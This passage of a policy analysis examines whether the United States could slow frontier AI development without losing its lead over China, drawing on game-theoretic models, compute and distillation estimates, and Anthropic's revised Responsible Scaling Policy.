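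Nobody can measure C either, so governments act on their estimates of it. The paper argues that these estimates are rising. Its evidence includes the 2023 open letter, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments founded after the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Most of this evidence predates the second Trump administration, and a president who calls fear of AI a hoax believes C is low. Two of its authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Their affiliation is a reason to be wary of the paper's optimism about public opinion. It matters less for the algebra, which anyone can check and which also shows when both countries would race.

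### Why both sides advance in Gan's game

Gan starts from the more familiar view that each country wants to advance AI regardless of what the other does. In his example, survival is worth 1 to a country and full control of the outcome is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally if they make the same choice. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

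| What a country does | What its rival does | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances | Pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances | Advances | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. In this prisoner's dilemma, advancing is better either way, so both countries advance and get 1.0 each, even though a mutual pause would have given them 2.5 each.

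The two games give different results because they assume different levels of danger in a race. Gan chose numbers that keep the order of the four payoffs fixed, and he says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. If the risk when both countries advance were above about 53% instead of 40%, with everything else the same, a country whose rival advanced would do better to stay paused, because letting the rival win would be better than joining a race that would probably kill everyone.

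In Gan's simulations, which use different inputs from his game, a full race carries an 80% risk. At that level, the leader would no longer restart its programme if it caught the follower cheating, because a race would be worse than losing. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of inspection could deter the follower. The same fear of AI that can make it rational to stop alone can therefore make a mutual pause harder to enforce. In the simulations, the threat becomes credible again after about six months of safety research, which makes a race more survivable.

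In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then dispute it. They argue that people may overestimate what a country gains by winning, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. Dung later co-wrote the moratorium paper. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) challenge the dilemma by starting from one of its premises, that superintelligence would bring decisive military superiority. They argue that anyone who believes this must also expect a race to provoke war between great powers, end in loss of control or undermine liberal democracy. On that view, the countries face a problem of trust, as in the Trust outcome above. Root's (2026) game model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also suggests that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

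### Six months behind, twelve months to catch up

Whether the follower can win also depends on how fast it advances once it has caught up with the leader. In Gan's model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Diffusion also closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the gap G each month, so the follower learns quickly from a leader who is far ahead and slowly from one who is close. Its total speed is a + δG.

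If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed. Starting from a gap of G, the distance left after t months is

(G + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower draws level when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG/a. Let u stand for δG/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. The catch-up time T is then

T = ln(1 + u) / δ.

To compare this with the lag, suppose that the follower was keeping pace before the halt, so that both countries were moving at a + δG. The lag is the gap divided by that speed, G / (a + δG). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

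T / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

Without diffusion, u is zero and the ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind needs six months to catch up. The ratio grows as the follower depends more on diffusion.

The inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. It puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Dividing the 12-month catch-up time by a six-month lag gives a ratio of 2. The formula yields 2 when u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress.

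On the scale used earlier, the leader is at 100, the follower is at 88 and both gain 2 points a month. The follower's own research would supply about 0.4 of its 2 points, and diffusion would supply the other 1.6. After the leader halts, the follower gains just over 8 points in the first six months. It then needs another six months to gain the last 4, because it has less and less left to learn from the leader.

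Gan's 80% follows from a guess that China would need a year without American labs, so the calculation cannot show that the year is right or that Chinese labs depend on American ones. The result is also sensitive to the lag. The same 12 months imply that diffusion supplies 94% of China's progress if China is four months behind, and 58% if it is eight months behind. ChinaTalk separately estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. Gan's algebra does show that the lead is the wrong limit for a halt if diffusion matters, which would make Amodei's limit too strict.

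A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead for longer than one that halts. If it moves at a speed ν, the gap settles towards (ν − a)/δ, and the follower never passes as long as ν is at least a. In the 100-point example, that minimum is 0.4 points a month, a fifth of the leader's old speed. If the leader halves its speed to 1 point a month, the gap shrinks from 12 points towards 4.5. A full halt once the gap is near 4.5 points would give the leader just under seven months before the follower drew level, instead of the 12 months it would have had from the original gap. If the leader instead slowed from the 12-point gap to 0.2 points a month, the follower would pass it after about 16 months.

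Gan's full simulation adds growing compute and AI that speeds up AI research. The leader normally spends half its compute on capability research and could cut this to about 0.9% without ever losing its lead. The cut can be this large because Gan assumes that a lab needs four times the compute to double its research speed, so cutting research compute 58-fold slows progress less than eightfold. If the leader instead spends 0.5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

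The comfortable threshold depends on the follower being very weak. In the simulation, the follower's own research achieves only as much as the leader could with 1.7% of its compute. If the follower relied on diffusion for 41% of its progress instead of 81%, it would catch a halted leader in 7.6 months. A follower that had as much compute as the leader and learned nothing from it would catch up in 4.4 months.

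A follower can also overtake the leader and still lose the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader waits 36 months and the follower passes it after a year. The leader still finishes first, at month 39.6, because the compute it accumulated while waiting lets it cover the whole distance in less than four months. The follower's temporary lead matters only if it can use that lead before the leader finishes, for example militarily.

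Policy can lengthen the catch-up time. Halving diffusion, through better security against theft and copying, raises it from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly the aim of chip controls, raises it to 13.3 months. AI Futures Project adds that American labs cannot yet keep out a major state's spies. In a race, China could therefore steal the most capable models shortly after American labs build them. If labs used a slowdown to improve security, the United States might have a larger lead than if it had raced.

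### What a year's halt buys

Gan also estimates how much safer the world would be. His simulation covers a future period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The danger in any month is

(danger of having AI this capable + danger of the latest increase in capability) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal 5% of compute multiplies all later danger by 0.36. If the leader pauses and moves its research compute into safety, learning runs a little over twice as fast, and by the paper's formulas a year of it multiplies later danger by about 0.11.

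The results depend heavily on what happens after one country finishes. Gan's main assumption is that the danger ends for both countries as soon as either reaches the end of the period. Under his alternative, each country's AI remains dangerous until that country has finished too. The probabilities of catastrophe are:

| | Danger ends when one country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
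| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Under the main assumption, a 12-month halt by the leader alone reduces the risk almost as much as a mutual halt of the same length, to 29% rather than 27%. The follower's cooperation matters mainly because it allows a longer pause. The leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, but a mutual pause of 36 months would bring the risk down to 2.3%.

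Under the alternative, the unilateral pause still lowers the risk, but only from 99% to 94%. The pause makes the leader more likely to get through the dangerous period safely, but it does not make the follower's AI safer, and the follower then goes through the same period with less safety knowledge.

Much therefore depends on why the danger would end once the first country finishes. Gan suggests a "defensive intervention", in which that country uses its AI to stop the other's from doing harm. This assumes a great deal of power, resembling a decisive strategic advantage used for protection. Someone who doubts that AI will give any country such power should give more weight to the 94%, but has less reason to fear coming second. The moratorium game has the same assumption built in, because it ends when one country builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues list this among its limitations.

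The leader can help reduce the follower's risk by sharing what it learns about safety. If danger lasts until both finish and the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the leader's 12-month pause would leave a risk of 47% instead of 94%. Even if the follower did no better than now, publishing the results would do the leader little harm, provided that they didn't help with capabilities. Delay alone has much less effect. Under the main assumption, a 12-month pause in which the leader does no safety research and sells all its compute to customers leaves the risk at 71%.

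These percentages are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan fitted his model to AI Futures Project's 75% risk for a full-speed American takeoff, which the group offered "for the sake of example" and described as highly uncertain. The results also depend on the speed of progress. If the dangerous period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best unilateral pause starts in month 15 rather than immediately, and lowers the risk from 87% to 49%. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text, and says he checked all of it. Readers can verify the short catch-up formula by hand, but not the simulations.

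### Rules that slow the leader at the wrong time

Some of the rules that AI Futures Project proposes for American labs raise the global risk in Gan's simulation when the follower races. One is a ceiling on risk, under which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a monthly maximum. Another allows labs to use only older models for AI research. If the leader had no rival, Gan's version of the ceiling would reduce the risk from 75% to 65%, and his version of the older-models rule would reduce it to 68%. With the follower racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the older-models rule raises it to 87%.

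Timing explains the reversal. Three quarters of the danger in a full-speed takeoff falls in its last three months, when AI is most capable. Under a ceiling, the leader moves fast while the danger is low and slows down near the top. The follower draws close during this slowdown, so two highly dangerous systems exist side by side for longer. The follower's AI contributes 47 percentage points of the global risk, up from 13.

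Limits on compute spread the delay more evenly. If the leader spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety for the whole period, the global risk falls to 41%. Slowing down more than this doesn't help. If the leader spends only 0.85% on capability research, it barely keeps its lead, and the risk rises back to 67%, nearly all of it from the follower.

AI Futures Project ranks these rules almost in reverse order. It regards a well-run risk ceiling as the ideal and wants most of the delay to come late, when better AI can help with safety research. But its ceiling is more flexible than Gan's. The government would relax it if China sped up, and companies could meet it by choosing safer designs as well as by slowing down. The group also concedes that spending more time at lower capability may be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models. Gan's result is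 best read as an argument against a rigid ceiling when a rival can follow quickly.

Even that warning depends on when danger is assumed to end. If danger lasts until both countries finish, the risk is 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the older-models rule, compared with 99% for a full race, so neither rule raises the risk in these figures. The waiting period in Amodei's five principles works similarly to the older-models rule, but it lasts 60 to 90 days, much less than the nine months AI Futures Project suggests.

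This analysis applies to a government that can bind every lab in its country. A single company has less to gain from slowing down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

### A mutual pause gets harder to police

If both countries would gain from a mutual pause, the remaining difficulty is cheating. In Gan's game, a country that keeps the agreement gets 2.5. One that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't notice in time, and 1.0 if the rival notices and restarts. Inspectors therefore need only a 32% chance of discovering a violation, because the average payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from keeping the agreement. At that detection rate most attempts would still succeed, which a government worried about its survival might find unacceptable.

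Discovering cheating only helps if it happens before the follower has caught up. Catching up takes less time as the pause goes on because both countries keep adding chips, even though neither's AI improves. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to draw level, one that cheats after a year needs 8.6, and one that cheats after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to work increasingly fast to keep the same chance of catching it in time, which raises the cost of inspections. In Gan's example, after about 19 months inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from ever starting.

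The stored-up chips are also a danger if an agreement collapses. AI Futures Project calls them "dry tinder" because they could drive a very fast takeoff as soon as labs resumed work. It has proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's compute, to deter both from breaking the deal.

Goldstein and Salib argued that rivals have more reason to agree to a truce when the gap between them is small, but Gan's model suggests that they would also find it harder to keep one. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, each would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter violations. No agreement could then begin at Gan's baseline cost, but one could at half that cost.

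## Estimates of what a slower United States would do to Chinese AI

Gan based the 12 months on a guess about how fast China would move without American labs to follow. Other researchers have tried to estimate that speed from the age of the American models that Chinese models now match and the amount of compute each country has, both of which they can at least partly measure.

### How far behind Chinese models are

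Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index. By that index, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

The findings of Stanford University's AI Index seem to contradict this. It found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, The Next Web (2026) reported in April, even though American private investment in AI was 23 times China's. The 2.7% is a difference in ratings on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17% in 2023, according to War on the Rocks. Arena users see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one.

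A percentage of such a rating means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If the top rating is about 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, and a 40-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Voters prefer GPT-5 to its cut-down version, GPT-5-mini, about as often, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), although the small model does quite a bit worse on some other tests. So a near tie on Arena is compatible with a seven-month lag. On the Artificial Analysis index, which uses a wide range of benchmarks, the best public American model scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

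The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The narrowing may not have lasted, because in late November Tom's Hardware described the newest Chinese models as falling short of expectations, especially in cybersecurity.

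Release dates distort all of these comparisons. As scaling01 also points out, a developer that releases a model every six months can fall six months further behind between releases, then make up those six months in a day. American labs often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's estimate of seven.

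### Sixteen times the compute, thirteen months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated how far behind Chinese labs would be if only compute mattered. According to ChinaTalk's account, the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that gap should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, based partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained small models on the output of its reasoning model R1.

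80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. With that figure one can reconstruct the conversion from chips to months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13/4 = 3.25 months:

lead from compute = 3.25 months × log₂(compute ratio).

A fourfold gain is two doublings, or 6.5 months. What remains is another 6.5 months, close to the lag that Epoch measures.

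A fourfold gain is consistent with Epoch AI's review of the evidence, which suggests that distillation could make a lab's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the savings ranged from several-fold on a science test to more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, so a single benchmark can be badly misleading. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but other improvements also contributed. Distillation works less well when the student model is smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, and its smallest student scored 28.9%.

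Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives a similar proportion. He estimates that the Chinese lag could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the current lag at three to six months.

ChinaTalk thinks 6.5 months is somewhat too low, because distillation is only one channel of diffusion. Its own estimate without American labs to follow is 13 to 14 months. Adding the two extra months for unreleased models would raise that to 15 or 16, which is more than IFP's compute ratio explains. Either Chinese labs have some other disadvantage, or one of the estimates is too high.

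### Why one count gives nine and another sixteen

Parrack (2026) puts US AI compute at nine times China's in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. He compares whole countries, whereas ChinaTalk describes the figure of 16 as a comparison between top labs. That would explain at least part of the difference, although 80,000 Hours applies the 16 to the two countries as well.

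Parrack puts the ratio between one leading American lab and one Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5. An older Federal Reserve analysis, published in October 2025 and cited by Just Security, puts the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of 5.3. The ratio has probably grown since then. According to Brookings, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend just over $53 billion over three years.

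The logarithm softens these disagreements, but they still change the result. The table applies IFP's conversion to each ratio and subtracts a measured lag of 6.5 months:

| What is compared | Compute ratio | Lead from compute alone | Left for distillation to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top labs (IFP) | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Countries (Parrack) | 9 | 10.3 months | 3.8 months |
| Countries, 2025 (Federal Reserve) | 5.3 | 7.8 months | 1.3 months |
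| One lab against one lab (Parrack) | 3.5 | 5.9 months | none |

A ratio of 16 implies that Chinese labs are getting a great deal of help, because their own chips alone would leave them much further behind than they are. At a ratio of 5.3, their chips nearly account for their position, and a slower United States would hardly slow them. IFP's separate evidence on distillation supports the larger dependence, but it is limited.

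### What Chinese labs are accused of taking

According to LawAI, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. ChinaTalk attributes roughly 13 million of these to MiniMax, which focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software on its own. By September, Anthropic was reporting that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone.

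Not all of the accused accept this. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). When American officials raised the subject in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no commitments, a US official told Reuters, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

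Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its figures count messages, which is a poor measure of what a lab learned from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* accepts that distillation can help labs catch up faster, but judges that the operations Anthropic first described had a very mixed impact. War on the Rocks argues that distillation explains less than many in Washington would like to believe. It attributes R1's efficiency gains mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and says Moonshot developed its work on agent swarms itself.

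American labs have since made copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI both hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of large-scale extraction. Anthropic says early evidence shows distillers collecting 90-99% less data, though it expects them to adapt. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1% of attempts, down from 54%. The protection might cost Anthropic 5-7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

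If Chinese labs depend on American models as much as IFP believes, these measures should slow them noticeably, and there are signs that they have. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed the planned November release of its flagship GLM-5.5 partly because of the safeguards (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, about two fifths of the way from IFP's 6.5 months to its 13.

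This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from anonymous insiders and concerns release dates. Z.AI did release another model that month, GLM-5.4, and says it matches models three to four times its size. The safeguards also coincided with new American limits on chips, so their effects are hard to separate. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that action against distillation takes effect sooner, because it affects labs' updates to existing models. A chip shortage has more effect on pretraining the next generation.

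### Limits on compute and on automated research

Many safety rules would slow American labs too little for these estimates to matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reviews current bills, which ask companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could cause mass casualties. It describes these requirements as a relatively light burden. A limit on the compute that labs may use for development would be a much heavier one.

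By IFP's conversion, an American lab that halves its compute sets itself back by 3.25 months. It then continues at its old rate as long as its remaining compute keeps growing as before, so a lasting slowdown needs deeper and deeper cuts. What happens to the lead depends on how distillation responds. It might stay worth 6.5 months until China draws level. Or it might always close half of the gap, because a smaller lead leaves less to copy. Starting from a ratio of 16:

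| American compute falls to | Delay to American models | Lead if distillation stays worth 6.5 months | Lead if distillation closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its present level | none | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| A half | 3.3 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | none | 3.3 months |
| A thirteenth | 12 months | none | 0.5 months |

If distillation always closes half the gap, the United States could delay its models by a year and still be slightly ahead, because Chinese models would be delayed by six months. If distillation is worth a fixed 6.5 months, a delay of 6.5 months would eliminate the lead, as Amodei's rule predicts. The evidence does not settle which assumption is closer to the truth, but a fixed benefit becomes less plausible as the lead shrinks, because a lab that has nearly caught up has few better answers left to copy.

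ChinaTalk does not make this calculation, but it also expects such limits to shrink the American lead and probably not end it. With Parrack's ratio of nine, the longest delay before China catches up falls from 13 months to about ten. All these figures are based on the assumptions that compute is the only difference between the two sides and that Chinese compute does not grow relative to American compute.

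Parrack is more optimistic because he looks at research speed. He estimates that a leading American lab, with 3.5 times the research compute of a Chinese counterpart, does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The ratio of speeds is therefore roughly the square root of the ratio of compute, the same rule Gan uses. The American lab could cut its research compute to 29% of the present level and still match the Chinese lab's pace. If it kept twice the Chinese lab's research compute, it would move about 1.4 times as fast, and its lead would grow.

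That leaves far less room than the 58-fold cut in Gan's simulation, where the follower does much less research of its own. Parrack's comparison also leaves out copying. An American lab that matched a Chinese lab's research speed would still lose ground if the Chinese lab were also learning from American models.

A faster pace may also gain less than it seems to. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. If slower work prevents such setbacks, the time saved would offset part of the slowdown. But these setbacks happened at one company in one summer, and nobody knows how many a steadier pace would have prevented.

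Unlike a limit on chips, a limit on automated research would have a growing effect on the American lead over time. Epoch AI judged in April that using AI to speed up AI research gave frontier companies gains that were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. It expected that to change within a few years, and then the lab with the most compute could run the most AI researchers. The American lead could then widen even if the ratio of American to Chinese chips stayed the same. An American limit would therefore reduce today's lead only slightly but prevent much of its future growth. Chinese labs could automate their own research without any limit, though they would have fewer chips to run it on and fewer new American methods and models to learn from.

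### Holding finished models back

If American labs kept developing at full speed but released each model later, Chinese labs could not learn from a model until its release. ChinaTalk supposes that following American labs saves China about six months. Holding each model for an extra six months would then deprive Chinese labs of about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries' public models might hardly change.

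Suppose that Chinese models are seven months behind the public American frontier and nine behind the internal one, and that American labs add six months to the wait before release:

- If Chinese progress does not depend on released American models at all, the Chinese labs stay nine months behind the internal frontier but are only one month behind the public one.
- If each month of delay costs them half a month, they end up 12 months behind the internal frontier and four behind the public one.
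- If each month of delay costs them a full month, they end up 15 months behind the internal frontier and still seven behind the public one.

China does not gain on the American labs' real capabilities in any of these cases. It appears to gain in two of them, because only public models are benchmarked and sold to customers. A government that judged the race by Epoch's index would see Chinese labs catching up and might end a policy that was working. A release delay therefore requires a trustworthy measure of unreleased models, which embedded evaluators could provide.

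The delay would barely affect some Chinese labs. Interconnected argues that independent labs distil because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has barred the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to "truly surpass" the original. The Information, a technology publication, gave fear of the White House as another reason for the ban. Either way, a release delay would affect ByteDance less than it would a start-up such as Moonshot.

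Unreleased models can also be stolen. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight, and a delay without better security might only change how Chinese labs obtain the models.

The benefits of stopping distillation and delaying releases partly overlap, so they cannot simply be added together. If safeguards already prevented all copying, Chinese labs would be about 13 months behind on IFP's estimate, but their progress would not depend on American models. Neither a slower United States nor a release delay would then slow them much further. If copying continued, the lead would be about half as long, but each month of American delay would also delay China. Amodei's plan to widen the lead first would therefore weaken one of the best arguments that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. The plan would still give the United States more time,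 because a 13-month lead over an independent rival is longer than a 6.5-month lead over one whose progress does not slow.

### Pooled chips and American chips

China could try to make up for having fewer chips by pooling them in one project. AI Futures Project attributes the modest American lead partly to both countries dividing their chips among many companies. With Parrack's lab-to-lab ratio of 3.5, a project with all of China's AI compute would match a leading American lab if the largest Chinese lab now holds no more than 29% of that compute. If American labs had meanwhile halved their research compute, the project would need only 1.75 times what the largest Chinese lab has today.

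Hindustan Times reports that individual American technology giants have more chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, so even a complete pool would pose a limited danger. A pool would also have to take chips away from paying customers and run Nvidia and Huawei hardware side by side. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. The danger is greatest if Washington limits every American lab separately and forbids them to pool their chips in response.

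If export controls failed, that would matter more. Doubling China's compute reduces the part of the American lead that comes from compute by 3.25 months, the same as halving American compute. China is unlikely to double its compute soon with its own chips. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was improving but still faced major bottlenecks.

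Chinese firms get access to American chips in several ways. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of its top chips, although Beijing told its AI companies to hold off. Chinese firms also bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits, and others smuggled chips. Most important, Chinese firms rented chips in foreign data centres, especially in Malaysia and Singapore.

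A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of such rented computing. Operators that already provide it must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Moonshot relies heavily on foreign data centres. According to The Business Times, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses them entirely. Its next flagship model might then arrive around the middle of 2027 instead of January. Z.AI and DeepSeek are less exposed because they have been working with Huawei.

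These rules make an American slowdown easier only if they last. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticised officials for repeatedly acting too late, and found that controls constrain a whole industry more than any single training run. One strong Chinese model is therefore poor evidence that the controls have failed. Enforcement can work, as when Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

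There is little sign at present that a slowdown would send more American chips to China, even if American labs bought fewer. Amazon says it cannot meet its customers' demand for computing this year or next, so other buyers would take the chips. Under Parrack's version of pacing, American companies would also keep using their chips to serve customers and would limit only what they spend on research. But if American demand weakened, chipmakers would have a stronger motive to lobby for sales to China, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, already argues for.

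### Efficiency without American help

Chinese labs have a record of getting more from fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, the first reasoning model, though it calls the figure for o1 speculative. The shortage of chips may also encourage Chinese researchers to try risky ideas that larger labs would skip.

An idea closes the gap, though, only if it helps Chinese labs more than American ones. Chinese labs publish many of their methods, so American labs can adopt them, and a tenfold difference in compute stays tenfold. Labs also use most of their compute to test ideas, which favours labs with more of it, and some methods save more compute on larger models. Epoch AI therefore thinks that labs with less compute are, if anything, less likely to find new methods first.

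Copying ideas helps, but it takes time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, seven months after its release. Even a lab that understood a new method at once might need three months to train a model with it.

A slowdown would change the conditions this reply depends on. American labs would run fewer experiments, and Chinese labs that had relied on copying would have more reason to run their own. Hindustan Times warns that American labs may regret cutting their rivals off. Epoch AI does not rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models that would let a lab with less compute compete at the frontier. None of the estimates in months includes such a breakthrough.

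### Losing the lead by accident

American officials might also slow their labs too much and notice too late. Published estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from three months to about nine, and a rule that would be safe if the lag were nine months could let China catch up if it were only three.

How serious that would be depends on how fast the United States could recover. By Parrack's figures, an American lab that resumed full-speed research would gain about 0.9 months of Chinese progress on its competitor every month, so it could make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. But this assumes that both labs have equally good models to help with their research, and a Chinese lab in the lead would have better ones.

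Parrack adds that the United States would keep a second advantage even at parity. With nine times the compute, it could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. If China used half of its one unit of compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This is a good reason to doubt that a brief loss of the lead would mean defeat, but it is less reassuring if one better model can do what many weaker ones cannot, or if attacking is much easier than defending.

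### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She infers from the policies on offer that the implicit answer is "the larger the lead, the better". *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, her paper, argues that the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Benchmarks have shown China behind for at least a year, yet people keep finding other signs that it is winning, often by mistaking its ambitions for achievements. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

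Some of this anxiety is reasonable, because benchmarks miss things and the estimates vary widely. But anyone who would accept a slowdown only with a larger lead can be asked how large, and the estimates make it possible to answer. Under IFP's conversion, if distillation always closes half the gap, the United States would need about 13 times as much compute as China to delay its models by 12 months without falling behind. It already has more than that by IFP's count, but not by Parrack's.

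## Companies that pledged to pause, and companies that paused

According to the futility argument, if one company pauses, its competitors will carry on and take the lead. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this as a reason for withdrawing a promise to pause. Within seven months, Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work anyway.

### The promise and what replaced it

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. If the safeguards were not ready when a model was about to reach the next level, Anthropic would stop developing and deploying it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

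Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic had therefore allowed for the futility argument in its policy more than a year before it dropped the promise.

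Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In it, the company argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

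The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

An appendix describes when Anthropic would still delay a model, but these promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

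| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
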